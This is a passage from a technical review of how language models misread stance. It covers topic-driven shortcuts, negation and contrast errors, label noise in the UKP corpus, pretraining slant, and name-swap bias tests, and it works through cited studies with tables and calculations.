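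| Reader | "For" sentences mislabelled | "Against" sentences mislabelled | Total errors in 1,568 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the topic | 16% | 16% | 249 |
| Uses the topic correctly (w = 1) | 29% | 7% | 215 |
| Underweights the sentence (w = 0.3) | 68% | under 1% | about 320 |

The sound reader makes the fewest errors, and its error rate is about four times as high on "for" sentences as on "against" sentences. A ratio of 4.3 would therefore be close to the sound reader's, and a ratio of 1.8 would be below it. A reader with a w of 0.3 would have a ratio of about 100.

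This calculation leaves out the neutral label, so it can't give a value of w for gpt-oss-120b. A severe form of the shortcut could still be causing errors where the model answered "neutral", but a higher error rate on the unpopular side is not enough to identify it.

### What the printed examples show

For the death penalty, Pietroń and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the defects in death-penalty laws, which the Supreme Court conceded in the early 1970s, have hardly changed since. Its corpus label is "no argument", and they call it a description of procedural developments. But a reader could easily take it as a reason to oppose the death penalty, since it says that the laws were defective and that reform didn't repair them. A model that answers "against" may therefore be relying on the sentence's content rather than the topic's usual framing.

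Their marijuana example is a clearer mistake. In it, the writer points out that cocaine has a medical purpose and that doctors can prescribe it, yet drug cartels control its production. The corpus label is again "no argument", and gpt-oss-120b answered "for". The model may associate marijuana with supportive arguments. It could also have relied only on the half of the sentence before "yet", which sounds favourable, and that would lead to "for" on any topic.

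The label for "Some abortions happen because of societal pressures" is also debatable. The corpus labels the sentence "against", and gpt-oss-120b read it as "for", which is the opposite of the usual direction of the abortion errors. But the sentence reports a cause and states no judgement. If a sentence about uncorrected defects in the law is merely descriptive, this one seems at least as descriptive, and "no argument" would be a defensible label.

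### Rereading 442 disagreements

Doubtful labels are common enough to affect the totals. In the pilot check described earlier, an annotator reread GPT-5.2's disagreements with the corpus. The check used the abortion sentences because GPT-5.2's accuracy on them, with the prompt about public debate, was closest to its overall average. These are the results for all 442 sentences.

| Annotator's view of the sentence | Sentences | New label differs from the corpus | New label agrees with GPT-5.2 |
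| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borderline | 205 | 90 | 83 |
| Clear | 237 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 442 | 96 | 87 |

The annotator sided with the model in 87 cases, leaving 355 that Pietroń and colleagues count as real errors. Counting the 87 as correct would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to about 82%. This assumes that the model was right wherever it agreed with the corpus, but nobody reread those cases. Pietroń and colleagues describe the annotator's check as too limited to be statistically significant.

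The check shows that bad labels can't explain most of the errors. It provides little evidence about topical association, because the 355 errors are not sorted by direction. GPT-5.2's accuracy and recall on this topic and prompt imply that about three quarters of the original 442 disagreements were neutral sentences that it classified as arguments, so polarity errors can be only part of the rest.

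The death penalty showed the strongest apparent bias, but unreliable labels may have made it look worse than it was. Its labels were the least reliable, with the lowest agreement between crowd and experts in the comparison by Stab and colleagues.

### Contrast, inference and negation

Pietroń and colleagues also sorted errors by the kind of language involved, and most of the categories are unrelated to the topic. Based on the detailed results, the three models made about 52,700 errors on the UKP corpus across the four prompts. The last column gives each category as a share of that total.

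| What the error involved | Errors | Share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast words ("but", "although", "despite") | 6,876 | 13.0% |
| Facts or statistics taken as neutral information | 2,030 | 3.9% |
| Irony or counterfactuals | 1,392 | 2.6% |
| Inference words ("because", "therefore") | 1,291 | 2.4% |
| Context from the wider debate | 1,146 | 2.2% |
| Implied criticism that the model missed | 813 | 1.5% |
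| Meaning added beyond the text | 685 | 1.3% |
| Emotional, informal language | 617 | 1.2% |
| "It", "this" or "that" referring to an earlier claim | 433 | 0.8% |
| Multiple negation | 154 | 0.3% |

Contrast seems to be ten times as big a problem as added meaning. Pietroń and colleagues explain that in a sentence with "but" or "although", one clause usually concedes something and the other states the conclusion, and that the models often based their answer on the concession. This would be a failure to understand grammar, and it would happen on any topic.

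Counting the errors that contain "but" doesn't show that the word caused them. To show that, the study would also need to report how often the models succeeded on sentences with the same words, and it doesn't. If about one sentence in eight in the corpus contains a contrast word, then 13% of the errors would contain one even if contrast made no difference. The topic errors had the same problem, so the grammatical explanation deserves the same suspicion.

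Nearly two thirds of the contrast errors were also on neutral sentences. The models read 2,310 of these as "against" and 2,032 as "for", an almost even split. Following the wrong clause would explain some errors, but neutral sentences make no argument, so the models had no conclusion to miss.

The categories also overlap with the topic explanation. The sentence about societal pressures, which is the example for added meaning, also contains the inference word "because". The example for wider context is a different kind of mistake from topical association, although the category sounds similar. The sentence says that DNA cloning has helped create more nutritious plants, and the corpus counts it as support for cloning. The DeepSeek model answered "no argument" because the sentence didn't address the ethics of cloning humans or animals. The usual debate about cloning seems to have changed what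 the model treated as relevant, without biasing its answer toward either side.

In the second-largest category of errors, with 2,030 cases, a model treated a factual sentence as neutral and missed the argument in it. These errors are direct evidence against a general habit of answering from the topic. One such sentence cites a 2003 study in which students at schools without uniforms reported better self-perception. Gpt-oss-120b called it neutral, but the corpus labeled it "against", which is also the more common stance on uniforms, so a model that answered from the topic would have been right. About 1,222 of these errors came from gpt-oss-120b, the model that Pietroń and colleagues singled out for topic bias.

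### Negation failures can be association failures

Only 154 errors involve multiple negation, perhaps because few sentences contain several negations rather than because negation is a minor issue. In newer tests, negation still causes trouble. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and asked again. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name another city when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

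The dataset has 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks on facts, logic and images, with four forms of negation ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means"). The eight models gave the same answer to the original and negated questions in 37% to 71% of cases. Two fairly recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, also did poorly, repeating their answers 52% and about 40% of the time. Since only the negation changed between the two questions, this is experimental evidence that the models often fail to account for it.

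The rates on these questions can't be carried over to stance detection, where explicit negation may be much easier to interpret. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a reader might reasonably suspect a typing error, but negation in a real argument usually has a purpose.

Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This looks like the same shortcut in another task, with a strong association between Spain and Madrid outweighing a small word that should reverse the answer.

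Experiments on smaller models support this connection. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes completed with "bird". On 648 pairs of prompts, the models preferred the correct word in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds toward the word that was correct for the negated sentence. The "not" affected the models' predictions but was given too little weight, which is what a w below 1 would mean for stance.

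Zhou and colleagues then disrupted attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones, in the models' later layers. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They conclude that the later layers promote words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird", and override a negation that earlier layers had processed correctly. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they come from whichever starting layer worked best for each model.

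The two teams disagree about how models process negation when they get it right. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, while Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated idea, such as "mammal" for "not an amphibian". The teams largely agree that models fail when the pull of the original answer is stronger than the correction.

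A single error can be both a misreading of grammar and an answer from association. An error on "not" can be an association error if the model would have read the same "not" correctly had the wrong answer been less familiar. Testing the model on congruent sentences, where the correct answer matches the topic's usual framing, can still distinguish the two, since only a model that can't process the construction should often fail on those.

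Models can misread negation for reasons other than topic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a test by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Errors that increase with the number of negations look more like trouble with the wording itself than an effect of the topic.

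### Easy texts and hard texts

If models answer from the topic when the words are unclear, their errors should move toward the usual stance as texts become harder. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, provide data on this, although they designed their study for another purpose. SICI is a score for how much inference a text requires before a reader can tell its stance toward a target. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 4 on seven features, including whether the text names the target, whether the stance is indirect, and whether tone and stance disagree. The score combines the average rating with the highest one:

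SICI = 0.65 × (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The difficulty score runs from 0 for the easiest texts to 1 for the hardest. The highest rating gets extra weight because a single severe difficulty can hide the stance. Two other models rated a sample of 200 texts and largely agreed with GPT-4o-mini, but no human ratings were available for comparison.

Niu and Zhang then had four models, none newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, label 1,249 tweets from SemEval-2016 and 1,460 comments from VAST. Among texts with a real stance, accuracy was 75.5% for those with a score below 0.45 and 32.3% for those with a score above 0.70.

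The kind of error also changed with difficulty. On easier tweets, the models answered "against" too often. In the band where this tendency peaked, GPT-4o-mini answered "against" for 81.4% of the tweets and GPT-4o for 51.4%. On the hardest tweets, the models mostly answered "none", and GPT-4o-mini did so for three out of four tweets with scores above 0.8.

The excess of "against" answers on easier tweets could come from topical association, since "against" is the usual label for four of the five SemEval targets. It could equally come from a general preference for "against" or from reading negative tone as opposition. The fifth target, climate change, could help to separate these explanations because its usual label is "favour", so topical association would produce too many "favour" answers there. The figures for the bias combine all five targets, so they can't show whether this happens.

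The hardest tweets fit the association account less well. Among those above 0.70, 87 expressed opposition, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 68 of them "none". Guessing from the target would have given the right answer for most of these, but the models apparently did not use that association. At least when a "none" option exists, weak evidence can lead a model to abstain instead of choosing the usual stance. This resembles gpt-oss-120b's tendency to label factual arguments neutral.

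Niu and Zhang also tested simpler measures of difficulty. The density of negation words had almost no correlation with whether a model was right (−0.017). SICI's correlation was stronger but still modest (−0.24), accounting for about 6% of the variation in correctness. The negation result counts against the idea that negation itself explains many stance errors, but a count of negation words doesn't measure contrast and can't distinguish an easy "not" from a confusing one.

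### Incongruent sentences may be harder to read

It would help to know, for each topic, what share of "for" sentences models read as "against" and what share of "against" sentences they read as "for", leaving out answers of "no argument". If topical association causes the errors, the first share should be larger on the death penalty, and the difference should shrink or reverse on topics with a friendlier framing. If models have a general preference for "against", the lean should be the same on every topic. Pietroń and colleagues must have had these counts, and publishing them would have allowed a better test than the most common error per topic does.

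Even a clear result could have another explanation, because people who defend an unpopular position may write differently from people who attack it. A supporter of the death penalty who expects disagreement has reason to begin with a concession, as in "harsh but necessary", while an opponent can simply call it cruel. Incongruent sentences would then contain more contrast, more negative words and more indirect reasoning. Even a model that did not associate the topic with a stance would make more errors on them, and in the predicted direction.

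Statistical controls for contrast words and tone would reduce this problem, but only for the features measured. To remove it, an experimenter has to keep the sentence and change the topic, or keep the topic and change only the words that set the direction of the stance.

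## Where the associations come from

A model can learn to link a topic with a stance during *pretraining*, the stage when developers first train every language model on a huge body of ordinary text. It can also learn the link from a labelled dataset, if someone trains it on one. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction for a related task, where a bias from pretraining can look just like a bias from quirks of the labelled data.

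A model that labels sentences zero-shot is more likely to get these associations from pretraining than from labelled examples. Most of the older research is about classifiers trained on labelled examples, but it is still useful because it shows how a system can score well while ignoring half of the question.

### Classifiers that never see the target

*tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) tested how much information about its target a stance classifier needs. It used WT–WT, a dataset of 51,284 tweets about five company mergers, four in healthcare and one in entertainment. A tweet's label is "support" if it suggests the merger will happen, "refute" if it suggests the merger won't, and otherwise "comment" or "unrelated".

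Researchers trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model often adapted for classification. One version received the tweet and the target, while the other, a *target-oblivious classifier*, received only the tweet. Both were trained on three of the four healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth. Both had an average macro-F1 of 0.720, compared with about 0.74 for human experts. The target-oblivious version scored slightly higher than the experts on two of the four mergers.

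The target made so little difference because only 2% of the tweets had different labels for different targets. The tweet's own words were usually enough to predict the label. For example, about 22% of the "refute" tweets contained the word "block". The target mattered more on the entertainment merger, where the target-oblivious version scored 0.347 and the other 0.433. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, the two versions were close again, at 0.675 and 0.695.

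Kaushal and colleagues then built a new dataset, tWT–WT, in which the tweet alone would not be enough. Take a tweet reporting that a court has blocked the merger of Anthem and Cigna, two health insurers. In the original data, it appears once, as "refute". The rebalancing has three steps:

1. Add a negated target, roughly "Anthem and Cigna will not merge". The tweet supports this, so it appears again as "support".
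2. Pair the tweet with a different merger, where its label is "unrelated".
3. Pair a random half of the "comment" examples and three quarters of the "unrelated" ones with negated targets, keeping their labels. Without this step, a negated target would always mean "support" or "refute", and a classifier could exploit that.

After the first two steps, the same tweet has three different labels. A classifier that can't see the target must give the same answer each time, so it can be right only once. On the new dataset of 111,596 pairs, the version that couldn't see the target fell to about 0.26, barely above the 0.22 for random guessing. The version that could see it scored 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the averaging method. TAN, an older system designed to use the target, also scored about 0.26.

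### Ignoring the target and ignoring the sentence

Kaushal and colleagues call words like "block" spurious cues, which seems too harsh. A tweet reporting that a court blocked a merger does indicate that the merger is in trouble. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, make a similar objection using replies to rumours on Twitter. They asked two annotators to judge each reply without seeing the rumour. In the test set, 72% of the denials were clear on their own, and a typical one was "Fake news". A target-oblivious classifier scored 0.75 out of 1 on the replies that were clear on their own and 0.35 on the rest.

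However, Li and Scarton also found that a classifier's answers can fail to depend on the target. They blanked out the rumour for a classifier trained on both the rumour and the reply. Even among denials that the annotators couldn't interpret without the rumour, about 70% of the classifier's answers stayed the same.

A target-oblivious classifier, which uses the sentence but ignores what the question is about, makes the opposite error from a model that takes the topical-association shortcut, answering from what the question is about and ignoring the sentence's stated direction. The table shows extreme versions of both errors, assuming the classifier learned its labels with the death penalty as the target.

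| Sentence | Target | Correct label | Ignores the target | Answers from the topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The death penalty is a just punishment. | the death penalty | for | for | against |
| The death penalty is a just punishment. | abolishing it | against | for | for |
| The death penalty is a cruel punishment. | the death penalty | against | against | against |
| The death penalty is a cruel punishment. | abolishing it | for | against | for |

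Each system gets two of the four rows right, but different ones. Negating the target exposes a classifier that ignores it, because its answer stays the same when it should change. A model that answers from the topic does change its answer when the target is negated, so only reversing the sentence exposes it. The WT–WT results show that a classifier can score respectably while ignoring the target. That is a different failure from topical association, so the results are not evidence of it.

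### Measuring how useful a cue is

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a classifier could gain from a single word. Each item in the task it studies has a claim, a reason and two possible *warrants*, which are assumptions connecting the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

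BERT's best run got 77% of the items right, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao suspected that it was relying on words in the warrants, so they defined three quantities for any such cue:

- **applicability** = the number of items in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants
- **productivity** = the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct
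- **coverage** = applicability ÷ the number of all items

When an item has two options, a cue helps if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. In 1,000 items, "not" would appear in only one of the two warrants in 640, and choosing that warrant would be right in about 390 of them. Guessing on the other 360 would get about 180 more right, for an overall accuracy of 57%.

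That is far below 77%, and the productivity of "not" was only 0.52 in the test items. BERT must have combined many cues. When Niven and Kao gave it only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%.

They then negated every claim, which makes the other warrant correct, and added these new items to the originals. Each word now appeared in correct and incorrect warrants equally often, so its productivity was exactly 0.5. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems right, at least on this task.

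A topic can also be a cue. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of labels for each topic in the UKP corpus, so the two measures can be adapted to topics. As a cue for "against", the death penalty topic has a productivity of 0.71, but it covers only 14% of the corpus's 11,139 arguments. Choosing the more common side on each topic would be right for 57% of the arguments, compared with 56% for always answering "against".

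So the labels in this corpus give a classifier little information about which side goes with which topic, except on the death penalty. If a model strongly associates the other seven topics with particular sides, it probably learned those associations somewhere else.

### Failure on new topics and new datasets

Researchers usually guard against topic-specific cues by training a classifier on some topics and testing it on another. Stab and colleagues set up the UKP corpus this way, with seven topics for training and the eighth for testing. Two studies from 2021 found that this was not enough to guard against those cues.

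Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, looked at which words influenced a BERT-based classifier. They used LIME, a method that removes random words from a sentence, records how the answer changes, and gives each word a weight. They then listed the twenty most influential words for each topic. By my count of the printed lists, 53 were topic words such as "guns" or "reactors", and only 19 were words that typically introduce an argument, such as "if" or "would". (Jakobsen and colleagues put the share of topic words at 62.5%, but their lists give about a third.)

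They also trained a classifier that used only grammatical words and 67 common words shared by all eight topics. On the UKP corpus, this restricted classifier did much worse than the ordinary one, with a macro-F1 of 0.501 against 0.642. On debates about vaccination, which neither was trained on, the restricted classifier did better, scoring 0.569 against 0.504. On a third dataset, it was ahead by only 0.014. Topic words apparently helped on related controversies but hurt on distant ones.

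These two comparisons on new data tested only whether a classifier could tell if a sentence was an argument. They show that a word like "guns" can make a classifier label a sentence as an argument when it isn't one, but they don't show that the word biases the classifier towards one side. This fits with newer models misreading many neutral sentences as arguments.

Reuver and colleagues repeated an earlier BERT experiment on the UKP corpus and examined the errors for each topic. On abortion, the classifier labelled 44% of the arguments in favour as "against" and only 33% correctly. On the minimum wage, it labelled 60% of the arguments on each side correctly.

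The classifier had seen no labelled sentences about abortion, so it can't have learned from labels that arguments about abortion are usually hostile. BERT may have learned that association in pretraining. But Reuver and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that people often support one thing by attacking another. For example, one sentence in favour of gun control warns that bullets in a crossfire would probably hit civilians, and the classifier classified it as opposition.

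Their death penalty examples also fit this explanation better. Three of the four printed errors are arguments against the death penalty that the classifier read as support, which is the opposite of the usual framing. "Mentally ill patients may be put to death" is one of them. Reuver and colleagues chose these examples because they seemed typical, so they can't establish a rate.

In a larger study, *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) extended the criticism from topics to whole datasets. They trained four BERT-like models on each of 17 datasets and tested them on all the others. The task was again to distinguish arguments from other sentences. The best score on a model's own dataset averaged 0.79. On other datasets, 97% of scores were lower than this, and 62% were under 0.65.

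They then deleted punctuation and function words, including "because", "therefore" and "against". This removed about half the words, so "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". For three of the four models, average scores across the pairs of datasets fell by at most 0.02. The average for the fourth, WRAP, which had extra pretraining on arguments, fell by 0.05. The three ordinary models evidently relied on what the sentences were about rather than how they were argued.

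Models fail on new datasets partly because the 17 datasets define an argument in different ways, so a correct label in one may be an error in another. One dataset's labels depend on the presence of five phrases such as "so" and "if", and models trained on it scored 0.96 there but no more than 0.63 elsewhere. Training on sixteen datasets together raised the average score on the seventeenth to 0.63–0.66, compared with 0.56–0.61 when models learned from only one.

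### How predicting words can tie a topic to a stance

Pretraining uses no stance labels. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token a little more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

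Suppose a passage begins "The death penalty is" and that, as with the arguments in the UKP corpus, 71% of writers continue with criticism and 29% with support. If a model gives criticism a probability of p, its average penalty is

L(p) = −0.71 ln p − 0.29 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.71, where it equals 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both continuations equal probability. Training therefore pushes the model toward the slant of the text. This can happen without the model having an opinion about the death penalty, because training makes words like "cruel" more likely after the topic's name.

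A language model continues a zero-shot prompt as it would any other text. The prompt contains the topic, the sentence and a request for a label, and the model assigns probabilities to "for" and "against". If the topic's name makes opposing words more likely in general, it may also make "against" more likely as the label, whatever the sentence means.

But the same training rewards attention to the sentence. After "The death penalty is harsh but", supportive words become much more common, and a model that ignored "but" would incur a larger penalty. The average penalty is lowest for a model that combines the topic and the wording correctly, which means w = 1. Next-word prediction therefore explains why a model would have a topic expectation, but not why it would give the sentence too little weight.

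Imperfect learning could be the missing part of the explanation. A topic's name appears near words of opposition in many passages, while any particular way of defending an unpopular position is much rarer, so a model has fewer chances to learn how to read it. If so, small models would be affected more than large ones. The prompt could also be the cause, since a request to label a quoted sentence doesn't look much like ordinary prose. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the mathematics.

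For the pretraining account to hold, four things must be true:

- The training text leans toward one side of a topic.
- The model absorbs this lean.
- The model applies the lean when it labels someone else's sentence.
- The lean can outweigh explicit words.

### Do models absorb the slant of their training text?

Most companies don't publish their training text, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three model families whose text is public: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. They sampled about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each pretraining collection. Only about 5% of the documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1.

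For eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, they calculated a score from the number of supporting documents S and opposing documents O:

(S − O) / (S + O)

The score runs from −1 to 1. For comparison, the death penalty arguments in the UKP corpus would score −0.42. Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements and collected 2,160 answers to each. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those of their training text at 0.88. Most of the *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants, already showed the correlation.

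This is the best evidence that training text tends to favor one side of an issue and that models follow it, but it's a correlation over only eight issues. Nobody changed the text to see whether the model would change. GPT-5.4 mini labeled the stance of each document, and its precision averaged 77% in a check against human labels. If it sometimes labels documents by their topic instead of what they say, its errors could make the stances in the training text look closer to language models' opinions than they are.

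Ceron and colleagues also measured which views the models endorse, which may differ from the views they predict in other people's writing. A model could endorse a policy and still predict that most writing about it will be hostile. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) comes a little closer to labelling. It compares how models with different political leanings detect hate speech and misinformation, and reports that they may apply different standards depending on who is attacked or what the source is. Neither study tested how models read explicit stances that go against the slant of their training text.

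### When prior knowledge competes with the text

The closest controlled test of that conflict uses facts instead of opinions. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can tell if one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the correct answer became "no".

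In a separate prompt, they had asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had answered "true", it was about twice as likely to say wrongly that the new premise implied the hypothesis (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B are base models, so training as an assistant can't have caused the effect in them.

This design measures the model's expectation independently of its errors, which the topic-error figures don't do. It's still partly observational, because the hypotheses a model labels true may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. About a tenth of the random premises also turned out to imply the hypothesis. The models are old, and a memorized fact about George Bush may affect answers differently from a general impression of a debate. But the error is similar to topical association, since something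 learned in pretraining outweighs the sentence in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested another kind of conflict by giving models examples with reversed labels, so that positive film reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that followed the examples would reverse its own answers too. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels. The larger text-davinci-002 followed the examples, and its accuracy, scored against the normal labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

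*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) returned to this comparison with newer small models, which, according to its subtitle, "Cannot Flip Their Labels".

Later training can strengthen the meanings a model learned earlier. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after *instruction tuning* (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). When every label was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. This might suggest that models tuned to follow instructions are more prone to the topical shortcut.

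The experiment shows that knowledge from pretraining can compete with information in a prompt, and that model size and later training affect which has more influence. It doesn't show models misreading the sentence they have to label. A model that calls a glowing review "positive" despite examples with reversed labels has read the review correctly but hasn't followed the reversed labeling.

### An association that researchers put there

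A direct way to show that training creates an association is to build one into the training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this with grammar in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They wrote 21,606 training examples in which each kind of fact always had its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries and facts about artistic genres, for example, had different patterns, although all the patterns meant roughly "X is related to Y".

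Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these examples, then asked about the same facts using the wrong sentence pattern. In the largest chat version, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40. The models had learned to use the pattern as a clue to the kind of answer, even though it contained no relevant information. When the researchers kept the right pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 0.93.

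Because Shaib and colleagues controlled the training data, their results are strong evidence that training can create a misleading association and that the association can override meaning. Larger models didn't do much better, at least up to 13 billion parameters. But they added the association in a short round of later training, using a much more regular pattern than anything in ordinary text. The association also linked grammar to a subject area rather than a topic to a stance.

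Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. They tested OLMo 2 on tweets from Sentiment140, a labelled sentiment dataset that was part of its instruction tuning. With slightly reworded prompts, the model's accuracy was 0.85 on the patterns it had previously handled correctly and 0.48 on the others. This is weaker evidence, because sorting the patterns by earlier success would produce some gap anyway. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm what those models had trained on.

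The Sentiment140 example also makes the two sources of association harder to separate. Instruction tuning can include labelled datasets, so a model given a "zero-shot" test may already have been trained on thousands of labelled examples of a similar task. Quirks in those labels could then affect the model the same way label quirks affected BERT.

### Looking inside the model

If an association overrides a sentence, researchers should be able to find where in the model this happens. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave rewritten political statements to four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and took measurements inside the models. They started from 239 policy statements, such as "event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate", and used six kinds of rewrite.

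Two kinds reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or by substituting an opposite such as "unable". The other four kept it:

- switching between active and passive
- moving part of the sentence to the front with "It is"
- doing the same with "What"
- replacing a verb with a phrase, as when "request" becomes "make a request for"

The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Huang and colleagues counted an error when a model's answer changed sides although the meaning hadn't, or stayed on the same side although the meaning had reversed. The models erred most often when the meaning was reversed. Each model's highest error rate was between 14.3% and 27.0%, and the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one.

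A model could agree with both a statement and its opposite because it responds to the topic and neglects the direction, or because it tends to agree with everything. The figures leave out every pair in which the model had no clear leaning on one side. Such pairs were common in the larger models, so their lower error rates may partly reflect more neutral answers. The models were also giving their own views, so there was no writer whose stance they could misread.

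Huang and colleagues examined the model's internals with *activation patching*. They ran the model on the original statement and saved its *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced one layer's activations with the saved ones, and checked how far the answer moved back toward the original. They patched only the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original answer best.

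This result narrows down the location less than it seems to, because the full output of a late layer contains nearly everything the model has worked out by then. Pasting it in should therefore bring back the old answer. Huang and colleagues say they found places where the answer can be restored, not where the effect of the rewrite begins. For the reversals, they also tested only pairs in which the model had changed sides correctly. This left out the cases in which the model failed to respond to "not", which matter most for topical association.

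The negation experiments by Zhou and colleagues are more informative here. Disrupting the later layers made models better at sentences containing "not", which is direct evidence that an association was overriding words the model had already processed. But the experiments used sentences about animals and other simple facts, so applying the result to stance is an inference.

An experiment on stance itself would have to change the training text. Researchers could invent a policy that no existing text discusses and write two collections of articles about it, one mostly supportive and one mostly critical. They would continue pretraining two copies of the same model, one on each collection, and then give both copies the same explicit sentences for and against the policy. If the associations come from pretraining, each copy should misread sentences that take the side that was rare in its collection.

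## Associations carried by names, parties and single words

Anyone can change a name in a sentence and ask the model again, whereas retraining a model on slanted articles is slow and expensive. If the label changes, the name probably caused it, because nothing else in the sentence is different. These swaps are the most direct evidence that associations affect labels. A changed label isn't always a mistake, since a careful reader can also use a name to work out what a sentence means.

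### One sentence and 1,319 politicians

The sentence "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is mildly favourable to X, whoever X is. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) used 450 sentences from European news to test whether models give the same answer regardless of who is named. The task was to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral toward a named person. This task is closer to stance detection than ordinary sentiment analysis is, because the answer depends on the target.

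A third of the sentences were positive, a third negative and a third neutral. The researchers rejected sentences that identified the original person, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, from far left to far right, and ran seven models in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This produced 593,550 predictions for each model in each language, or nearly 25 million in all.

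To measure how much the labels varied, they used entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and highest when the labels are evenly split. For one sentence it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

where the three p's are the shares of names for which the model answers "positive", "neutral" and "negative". A label that never occurs adds nothing. The *inconsistency score* of a model in one language is the average of H over the 450 sentences.

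Suppose a model labels the sentence about the conflict positive for 1,055 of the names, neutral for 198 and negative for 66. The shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The paper doesn't specify a base for the logarithm, but with base 2 the calculation is

H = 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.88

The highest possible value is 1.58. Two more invented patterns for the same sentence show what the score leaves out.

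| Pattern | Positive | Neutral | Negative | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly right | 1,055 | 198 | 66 | 0.88 |
| Mostly wrong | 66 | 198 | 1,055 | 0.88 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 1,319 | 0 |

A low score therefore means that a model is consistent, but it could still always be wrong. The score also doesn't depend on which names get which label, so it would be the same whether the 66 negative answers were all for far-right politicians or scattered at random.

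All 42 combinations of model and language scored above zero. Zero is too strict an ideal for some of the sentences, though Elbouanani and colleagues treat it as the ideal for all of them. One sentence that passed their filter reports a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. Replacing Mussolini with a democratic politician gives the sentence a rather different meaning, and a good reader might change the label.

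### Which names attract negative labels

The direction of the bias comes from averaging the labels for each political group. Left, centre-left and centrist politicians got more positive labels than average, and right-wing and far-right politicians got more negative ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. (The published significance tests for GPT-4o-mini are identical in English and Chinese to the fourth decimal place, so one set is presumably a copying error.)

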